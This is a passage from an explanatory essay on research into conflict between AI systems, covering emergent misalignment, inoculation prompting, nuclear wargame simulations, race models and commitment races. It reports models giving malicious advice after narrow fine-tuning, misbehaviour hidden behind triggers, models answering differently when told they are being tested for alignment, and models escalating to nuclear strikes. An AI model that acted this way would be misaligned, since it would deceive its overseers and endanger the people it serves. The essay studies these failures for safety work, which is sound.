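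The method cannot by itself make the agents honest. Under this rule, A gains another 1% of the territory for every percentage point it adds to the shared estimate, so each side has a reason to argue for a model in which it is strong. The method also doesn't stop agents from committing to incompatible rules for dividing the territory, as the Center acknowledges. Its main advantage is that it gives developers something definite to agree on in advance.

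### Spite and malicious personas

These bargaining methods assume that both sides would rather avoid the harm of conflict. A threatener that wants its target to suffer has no reason to settle for pressing a harmless button. The Center therefore also studies how an AI system might come to want to harm others, the last of its five causes of conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has recently run experiments on the personas of language models. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, and the center is most interested in traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. If traits come in bundles, teaching a model one bad habit in training could bring out others that nobody intended.

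#### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. On questions unrelated to code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

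When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The code was still insecure, but writing it no longer betrayed the user. This suggests that the models trained on the original examples had learned something about the sort of character who would write such code, as well as how to write it. In another experiment, the models misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could have missed the problem.

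Later experiments produced the effect with much milder data. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in how someone graded a poem. One of the models, GPT-4.1, wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another study from the Center, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on questions from the original experiment after training on data that only expressed unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. Further tests suggested that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause.

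#### Inoculation prompting

One countermeasure is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added a short instruction to the training examples, telling the model to show the unwanted trait, and then tested the model without it. In a simple demonstration, every answer in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with an instruction to speak Spanish learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was removed.

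According to the researchers, the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already specifies Spanish, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere else. Similarly, a model told to write insecure code can fit the data without becoming malicious. The method reduced emergent misalignment, and the Center reports that researchers at Anthropic used it to prevent the misalignment that can follow when models learn to cheat in training.

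The method has since turned out to have side effects. If every training example carries the same instruction, the model may show even the desired traits less often when the instruction is missing. Varying the instruction's wording helps with this but suppresses the unwanted trait less. A prompt similar to the original instruction can also act as a hidden trigger that brings the unwanted trait back.

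Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced these problems by leaving the instruction off clearly safe examples and giving those examples a variety of ordinary prompts. This worked even when only 5% of the data was clearly safe, as long as training repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the material. The unwanted trait then leaked no more often than in a comparison model trained on clean data.

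#### Why a group concerned with s-risks did this work

The Center considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure. A spiteful or sadistic system could want to make people suffer even when it had nothing to gain from a threat. Preventing spite could therefore avert some of the worst outcomes even if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended.

The other reason was strategic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* explains that many technical ways to reduce s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider field of AI safety, so the Center wanted a reputation in an area of research that these groups would recognise as useful. It considered studying how models behave in long negotiations, which is closer to its original concern, before it settled on personas.

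The experiments are indirect evidence about s-risks. Spite, in the sense that matters for conflict, is a willingness to give something up to make someone else worse off. Writing about enslaving humans in answer to a question doesn't show that a model would give up anything to hurt a rival. But the experiments do show that a developer can make a model broadly malicious by accident, with data that looks narrow or even innocent. That makes it harder to dismiss a spiteful AI system as something only a malicious developer would build.

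The Center's experiments on whether competitive games make AI spiteful would test this more directly, but its list of research for 2026 includes no results from them.

### The Center's programme in 2026

For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to hire one to three more researchers to study personas and to collaborate more with other AI safety groups. It also planned to turn its ideas about safe Pareto improvements into concrete, practical requests to AI companies.

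The Center on Long-Term Risk discussed draft proposals with outside experts at a workshop in February, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The experts advised it to clarify the theory further and to test AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The research agenda that followed in April was more modest about what to ask of companies. DiGiovanni wants them to avoid accidentally ruling out safe Pareto improvements where this takes little effort, and does not yet propose demanding changes to how they train AI.

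DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the rule would stop the surviving systems from adopting surrogate goals to limit further harm. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted, and expects the added risk to be minimal. A company might reasonably disagree, because the system itself would have to judge whether the exception applied, and a misaligned system could abuse it. Simpler requests, such as including good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data, would be easier to accept.

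The Center also plans to test whether models would make such mistakes themselves, by recommending irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, misunderstanding what a safe Pareto improvement is, or speaking too confidently about questions that experts have not settled. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of cases, and is unsure how much researchers can learn about later models by testing today's.

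By the summer, the Center had published a short report on its first tests and was building a benchmark to measure how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements. The update mentions no company that had agreed to a request. On personas, the Center had published the work on the side effects of inoculation prompting, along with a variant that uses a removable add-on to the model to strengthen the unwanted trait during training. In tests on five model families, the add-on offered better trade-offs between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones, though the size of the improvement was uncertain. The Center then decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

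Progress on safe Pareto improvements was slower because very few people worked on them. The Center planned a four-week online course for August, partly to find researchers to hire.

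## Does AI push people towards war and racing?

The human-conflict rationale assumes that AI makes war more likely and that competition leads people to build AI less carefully. These two claims rest on separate evidence. Researchers have studied war by putting language models into many simulated crises, while work on racing is still mostly theoretical.

### The first crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let language models make the decisions for rival nations and scored each action by its severity. All five models escalated to some degree. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, arms races began quickly among the eight simulated nations even from a neutral start. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model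 for answers that people prefer. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, but one model without it is weak evidence. No people played the game, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders.

In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They asked 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, to advise the US president in a wargame about a clash with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated teams of experts playing the same game. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions, rather than using a single escalation score. They found no significant difference for 13 of the actions with GPT-3.5 and 8 with GPT-4.

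In the first move, the models were more willing than the experts to escalate. GPT-3.5, for example, was more likely to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. But the simulated teams also favoured holding fire unless fired upon, which seems cautious. In the second move, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, there was no clear pattern. The models were supposed to imitate particular people but did so badly, since describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

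### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Payne ranked the 30 possible actions on a scale the models could not see. Concessions had negative values, nuclear signals started at 125, tactical nuclear strikes started at 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

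At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signals. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Threats seldom worked, since the other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. It lost every game against the other models without a deadline, but won 75% of its games with one. The median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and this is how GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, after choosing the already extreme levels of 950 and 725.

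Payne's rules probably explain part of this. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained ground, so a model that made concessions while its rival escalated would lose ground. A large enough lead won the game, and nothing after a deadline counted. People might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules, but the study had no human players, so Payne could compare the models only with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Payne notes that this record may partly reflect luck.

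*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, with no set goals and no list of moves to choose from. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side's instructions were to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but the results suggest that a model's goal can matter more than its weapons.

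Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts instead. Public writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with much less about accepting defeat or ending a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also publicly overstate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for players that found peaceful ways out until their instructions changed. Both explanations could be true, since a goal of winning could lead a model to draw on the more aggressive parts of its training texts.

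### Models as advisers

A government is more likely to ask a language model for advice than to let it command a nuclear arsenal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. The models could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, well below the 40% that random choice would produce. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear force most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it recommended no escalation 58% of the time.

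Payne's 95% is much higher than these figures partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, 46% of games would include it. A model that rarely recommends nuclear weapons could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis. The remaining gap between 46% and 95% may come from Payne's rules, the particular models or the pressure that builds up during a game.

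The advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, shuffling the options, all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study didn't ask human advisers the same questions, so it can't show whether they would have been more consistent.

Other experiments found that wording strongly affects models' choices. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more in a dispute over Greenland after prompts that emphasised coercion, while prompts about norms strongly reduced escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Nine models each made a single decision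 for a country whose rival had no nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. This got answers, but it may also have made the choice seem less serious.

Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to act as national leaders and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. Adding a sentence that said the model was being tested for alignment with human values reduced it to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without that sentence, the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models. With it, the chance of success was most important for only eight, and civilian casualties were most important for the other 12.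 A reassuring result in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

### Do people escalate too?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played the same simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models and students chose from fixed lists of actions, which the researchers rated on six levels of severity. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

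The students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Gemini and Claude escalated the most and ChatGPT changed relatively little, with the students in between. This is some evidence that the course of a crisis pushes people and models towards escalation. We can't infer much from it about heads of government, because the human players were students who faced no real consequences.

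War games may themselves encourage escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more nuclear use because they hide the human and ethical consequences of war. Lamparth and colleagues report that early US attempts to replace human players with computers did produce more nuclear use. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

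The simulations also don't test much of the human-conflict rationale. They proceed in turns, so they can't show whether automated weapons would leave people too little time to stop a mistake. They also don't cover whether cheap cyberattacks would provoke wars. The simulations are good evidence that language models can be erratic and sometimes aggressive in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that AI will make war between people more common.

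### How much do armed forces delegate?

The danger from an aggressive model depends on how much power people give it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the United States has used AI systems to support decisions in its war against Iran. Fujimoto and Benz describe commercial command systems that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The US military is also building a network that links information from all its forces, with AI helping commanders interpret it. One priority is to include nuclear command and communications. AI could then affect what commanders believe during a crisis, though this does not mean it would decide to launch nuclear weapons.

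Jensen and colleagues report that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises do not stop AI from determining which warnings a leader sees or which options staff prepare. Governments may also have a reason to delegate control to machines. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

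People do not always follow AI advice, however. In Kahn's study, West Point cadets and members of the public identified targets, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less likely than the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. Training may therefore reduce the danger, although officers in a war have less time and more to lose than cadets in an experiment.

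Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, but they disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding. Russia and the United States have both resisted a binding treaty.

### A model of a race

Rivals can endanger each other through AI even if they never go to war. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' maximum. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

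In a simple example with invented numbers, a firm that develops AI at full speed raises its own profits by 6% a year and lowers its rival's by 3%. Safety research can keep up with a firm that develops AI at half speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant 2% annual risk of disaster. Both firms discount future profits at 9% a year.

If both pace themselves at half speed, their profits grow by 1.5% a year without risk. Each firm is then worth 1/(0.09 − 0.015) = 13.3 times its current annual profits. If both race, their profits grow by 3% a year, but the risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits in the same way as discounting. Each firm is worth 1/(0.09 − 0.03 + 0.02) = 12.5 times current profits. The table shows what one firm is worth if both keep to the same speed forever:

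| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 13.3 | 9.1 |
| Firm races | 15.4 | 12.5 |

In the model, each firm can see how fast the other is going and respond. If a firm speeds up and its rival immediately does the same, the first firm gets 12.5 instead of 15.4, so it does better to keep pacing and get 13.3. Mutual racing is also stable, because a firm that slows down gains nothing if its rival keeps going. If the firms had to choose once and for all, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both would race.

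More generally, let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own racing raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's racing lowers them. With a constant annual risk λ, the model has three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint between evenly matched firms is not stable.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
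- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable but unconditional racing is not, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the example, the boundaries are 1.5% and 3%. At a risk of 1%, mutual racing would be worth 14.3, more than pacing, even though it would carry an 18% chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms would accept that danger because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Faster safety research would also help. If it could keep up with development at three-quarters speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.75% and 1.5%, so a 2% risk would rule out unconditional racing.

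Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see each other's AI only when it is deployed. In their example, pacing can survive a delay of up to about five years before a rival finds out if the risk is 2%, but only about 11 months if the risk is 1.6%. With a longer delay, a firm could gain too much before its rival found out. This version of the model assumes that AI is dangerous only after deployment, which is optimistic because a system could escape or be stolen before release.

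The firms in the model also agree about the risk. If one firm put it at 2% and the other at 1%, the second would expect to gain from racing even if its rival responded at once. Disagreement could therefore start a race that both firms would avoid if they shared the higher estimate.

### Should a country try to win?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case depends on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, it matters greatly who that is, and a rival is racing or soon will be. A US government plan published in 2025 called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. Many supporters of racing accept that AGI is dangerous but think losing to an authoritarian state would be worse.

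They have other reasons for speed, since AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and the sooner it does, the better. Alignment research may also need more capable AI, both to study and to help with the work. This last argument challenges an important assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that safety research can catch up during a pause. It could not catch up if it stopped whenever AI development did. But researchers can still learn from existing AI systems, so the argument is stronger against a long pause than against a modest slowdown.

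Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases several dangers, including loss of control over AI, misuse and preventive war. They also question whether the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. They argue that a country can use cooperation, deterrence or its own restraint to influence whether a rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their opponents' view as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that racing also creates a danger that lowers each side's payoff by 2 if one side races and by 3 if both do. Racing alone then yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the other side is racing anyway, racing yields −1 and holding back yields −2, so each side does best by doing whatever the other does. They accept that racing may make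 sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

The argument depends on how much danger racing adds and how much a winner would gain, and neither has been measured. A selfish country should race if racing is only slightly dangerous and victory brings lasting dominance, but not if either condition clearly fails.

### Calls to slow down

The leaders of the largest US AI companies now publicly support slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh write that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to pace AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly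 protect the companies already in the lead.

An agreement to slow down would need a measure of how far each company's AI had advanced. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A company could use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, to make its AI much better at dangerous tasks while staying within a perplexity limit.

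In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on rivals noticing quickly when a firm speeds up. Measuring a firm's speed poorly has much the same effect as noticing late. The company leaders' statements suggest that they see a danger in racing and would prefer to slow down together, as in the middle range of the model. But it is easy to support a slowdown in public, and the companies have not shown that they would give up a lead to keep an agreement.

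### What would separate AI's effect from people's?

League and Dawson propose a way to test whether models escalate because of their training or because of the game. They would run one fixed model through the same crisis a few hundred times, varying whether the model is given a goal or chooses its own, and whether it picks moves from a menu or writes its own. If the model escalates only when it is given a goal, the results of earlier experiments may reflect the rules of the game more than the models.

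People should also play the same game as the models. If they use nuclear weapons about as often, the crisis or the rules are more likely to be the cause than the models. To learn how AI affects human decisions, researchers could randomly give teams of experts an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. If the teams with AI advisers escalated more than both other groups, this would be good evidence that AI was responsible. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a similar design, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies used in 2023. It ran randomised crisis games with experienced national security professionals, varying what they knew about a rival's use of AI.

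Small effects would be hard to detect. Researchers would need nearly 400 games in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 40% to 50% of games. The two groups together would need almost 4,000 experts if teams were as large as those in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. About 40 games per group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60%.

Military records could provide evidence from real conflicts if they included, for each decision, what the commander intended before seeing the AI system's advice, what the system recommended, and what the commander then did. If commanders often planned to wait but attacked after the system recommended it, that would suggest that AI was causing escalation. If they often attacked despite advice to wait, the pressure to escalate would be coming from people.

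## Will more capable AI systems settle their disputes without help?

The language models in these war games were often bad at ending a crisis, but the case for studying conflict between AI systems concerns systems that may be far more capable. Greater capability could bring peace by itself. Fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so two systems that go to war have missed a deal that would have left both better off. People miss such deals partly because they can't look into each other's minds or bind their future selves, but capable AI systems might be able to do both.

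In the territorial dispute where A and B disagreed about who would win, their AI systems could inspect each other's code, or prove a claim about A's strength without revealing how A planned to fight. Once both sides agreed on the odds, they could divide the territory without fighting. If the problem was instead that A would be stronger next year, A's system could adopt a rule, visible to B, that held it to this year's bargain.

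The strong form of this view is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" and credits the name to Dafoe. If the hypothesis is right, conflict between AI systems is a much weaker reason to treat cooperation as safety research.

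Researchers who work on AI conflict accept part of the argument that more capable systems will settle their disputes without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, because cooperation is useful for many goals. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

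One of those arguments is that capable agents won't risk a fight that both would regret, but they might if they misjudge each other. In Clifton's version of Chicken, driving on is better than swerving whenever the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. If each driver puts that chance at 95%, driving on is worth 0.45 on average and swerving is worth −0.05, so both drive on and lose 10 each. Each driver made the best choice given its mistaken belief about the other. Reading each other's code would have corrected those beliefs, but only if the drivers had done so before committing themselves.

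### Commitment races

An agent may have a reason to avoid learning about threats against it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

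When two such agents play Chicken, the race goes like this:

1. If A throws out the steering wheel and B notices in time, B has to swerve.
2. B can foresee this, so B wants to commit before it learns what A has done.
3. A can foresee that too. If both commit in ignorance of each other, they crash.

An agent counts as committing first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier, so it can gain by staying ignorant. The agents would do better as a group if they learned about one another before committing to anything, but each does better individually by committing early, when it knows less and is more likely to make a mistake.

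Kokotajlo gives an example in which two well-meaning AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Years later they meet and discover that they define bullying differently, each using a different standard rule for fair bargaining.

The two rules can easily give different results. Suppose systems A and B must divide 100 units of computing power, and A has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, which is 50 for A and 100 for B, so A gets about 33 and B about 67. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, each treats the other's request as attempted extortion, which both have already committed to punish.

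Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so one objection is that they should be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, while an AI system might only have to change its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than any person, and a threat may be large enough to outweigh concern for reputation. Another objection is that a system gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

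#### Can a fair policy stop the race?

A popular remedy is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose that two systems are dividing 100 units, that an equal split is fair, and that both get nothing if they fight. A system with this policy could accept a demand for 60 with 80% probability and a demand for 80 with 60% probability. A rival that knows the policy would get 48 on average from either demand, so it does better by asking for half and getting 50.

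The remedy works if nearly everyone adopts it, but DiGiovanni points out that it depends on the rival choosing its demand in response to the policy. The fair-minded system won't adjust its policy to the rival's demand because that would let the rival exploit it, and the rival may refuse to adjust for the same reason. If the rival has already bound itself to demand 80, the two fight 40% of the time and the fair-minded system gets 12 on average.

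DiGiovanni doubts that very capable agents would all discover the best way to bargain and adopt it. Capable reasoners can be expected to find the most effective method for most problems, but in bargaining that method depends on the opponents an agent expects to meet, and agents with different histories may expect different opponents. An agent may also need to make a critical bargaining decision long before it reaches its full capability.

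Another suggestion is that agents need not bind themselves in advance. An "updateless" agent does what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, and ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni agrees that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked another reasonable standard of fairness. But if two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without being able to see each other's moves.

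This question is hard to settle. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist outside influence simply by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw in this argument and retreated to the narrower claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

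Commitment races show that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee peace, but they don't show that war is likely. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be the exception, because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. Kokotajlo isn't sure the problem is a big one. Agents that can communicate easily and wait before binding themselves have little need to race. The danger is greatest when agents can make irreversible commitments early, but optimists expect that same ability to help agents keep agreements.

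### When work on conflict would make a difference

Clifton and colleagues ask whether capable AI systems would fight despite the losses, and whether aligning them would be enough to stop it. If alignment would be enough, research aimed specifically at conflict might be unnecessary, even if some capable systems would otherwise fight.

Capable AI systems would fight if they did not find conflict costly, so that no available outcome was better for all of them than fighting. They would also fight if they became able to wage war before they became able to avoid it. In principle, systems could prevent wars caused by private information or commitment problems by inspecting each other and making credible commitments. However, these tools may be risky to adopt early on, while several AI systems are rapidly gaining power. For example, a system that opens its code to a rival may reveal its own vulnerabilities.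 There may also be fundamental limits on how much computation can verify about a very complex system.

Even perfect inspection and commitment would leave two of the causes described earlier, incompatible demands and a wish to harm others.

#### If alignment succeeds

Clifton and colleagues use "intent alignment" to mean that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. They study conflicts that none of the overseers would approve of. They set aside wars that the overseers would approve of after careful thought, since those result from human motives and not from a fault in the AI.

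For aligned systems to start such a conflict, two things must go wrong. First, the systems must lack some skill needed to avoid it, or misunderstand what their overseers want. For example, a system might misjudge how bad its overseers would consider a particular war, or how the overseers would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. Second, consulting the overseers must fail to correct the mistake.

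Clifton and colleagues describe several ways more capable AI systems could fail to settle their disputes. Developers might lock in a design that can't solve information or commitment problems. Systems might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, so that consulting the overseers would no longer help. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to intervene while the systems acted on a misunderstanding.

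These scenarios are possible, but they all require aligned systems to fail at something their overseers would badly want them to get right. An aligned system that knew it was bad at bargaining could ask for help or refuse to make irreversible commitments. Conflict research would be most useful where a system doesn't recognise its weakness or has no time to ask for help.

#### If alignment fails

Clifton and colleagues also argue that developers might make a misaligned system less dangerous even if they can't choose its goals. They imagine AI security systems that train in a shared environment, where the developers keep whichever scores highest. Suppose two systems each earn 10 points, and one can give up 1 point to lower the other's score by 3. It then has 9 points and its rival has 7, so the developers keep the spiteful system. If they judged each system by its own score instead, spite would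 only lower that score by a point.

The developers can notice that the training rewards harming a rival, and change the training, without having to predict what either system will end up wanting. Similarly, an observer of human evolution might not have predicted exactly what people would come to value, but could have predicted from the competition among them that they would sometimes want to harm one another.

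Rewarding better behaviour has to work early, because once a misaligned system understands its training well enough to behave as the developers want while keeping its own goals, the rewards may no longer change those goals. A habit of harming one rival also might not turn into spite towards everyone.

Clifton and colleagues conclude that conflict research deserves some of the effort that goes into AI safety, although alignment research may turn out to be the better way to prevent conflict. They favour two projects. One would produce a manual to help the overseers of aligned systems stop those systems from locking in bad commitments. The other would study how training produces spite and inflexible commitments. They lay out possibilities without saying how probable each one is. They also assume that the expected losses from conflict are high enough to matter, which critics dispute.

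### Why not leave the problem to later AI?

Even people who expect bargaining to be difficult may doubt that anyone should work on it now. If developers first build aligned AI assistants, those assistants could study commitment races far faster than people can, so human researchers would do better to focus on alignment and leave cooperation for later. This argument grows stronger as AI systems take over more research.

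The Center on Long-Term Risk gave five answers in 2021:

- Alignment may fail early, in which case there will never be aligned assistants to ask. It would still be worth ensuring that the misaligned systems didn't carry out terrible threats or want to cause suffering.
- Early aligned systems will face a bargaining problem themselves when they design their successors. People need to understand bargaining well enough to know that they have not already locked in a behaviour that will prevent agreement later.
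- Developers may jump quickly to very capable AI without a series of weaker assistants along the way, so that people have to do most of the work themselves.
- The successors may face such fast-moving competition that they have little time to solve the problem.
- Knowing how far cooperation failures are preventable would help people plan now. For example, it would help them judge how long a world with several great AI powers might last and how much its conflicts might destroy.

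The answer about a sudden jump looks weaker now than in 2021, because developers have built a long series of increasingly capable systems. The answers about early misalignment and locked-in behaviour hold up better, because later assistants can't undo a decision that is already irreversible.

Those answers support a smaller programme than solving bargaining in general. Researchers would need to identify early decisions that could close off peaceful options, and keep AI systems from developing spite. They could leave much of the theory of fair division to later AI. Clifton and colleagues similarly accept that aligned assistants may be able to do much of the research, and recommend giving low priority to questions that can wait.

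### Does training for capability produce cooperation?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give another argument against the optimistic view. They argue that the usual way of building AI leaves out what cooperation requires. Developers train models on fixed collections of text, adjust them with a fixed measure of what people prefer, and test them on fixed sets of problems. None of these responds to what the model does, as people, institutions and other AI systems do once it is in use. They call an approach that ignores these responses "solipsistic".

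In one imagined case, three AI booking services in San Francisco learn to make phantom reservations to secure tables for their customers. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing systems count the phantom reservations as real demand. Although each system does its job, together they leave tables empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to eat out that evening.

Trivedi and colleagues describe such a strategy as self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the faster others change the behaviour. Let *a* be what a system gains from being slightly more aggressive if nobody reacts, *k* the strength of its rivals' reaction, and *b* what each unit of that reaction costs it. The change in its actual performance is

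*a* − *b* × *k*.

Suppose one extra phantom reservation per customer raises a service's success rate by 2 percentage points if its rivals do nothing. If each rival responds by adding half a phantom reservation per customer, and every full reservation they each add lowers the service's success rate by 6 points, the rate falls by 1 point overall (2 − 6 × 0.5 = −1). Tests on past data would show a 2-point improvement, but customers would be slightly worse off.

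Trivedi and colleagues argue that making an AI system more capable won't necessarily let it predict how others will react, because predictions change the behaviour they describe. Financial models, for example, have grown more sophisticated for decades without producing reliable long-range market forecasts, because traders act on any pattern they find until it disappears. They add that even a system with perfect foresight would lack the right to settle other people's disagreements for them. Open societies expect people to have a say in decisions that affect them.

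#### Where the argument is open to doubt

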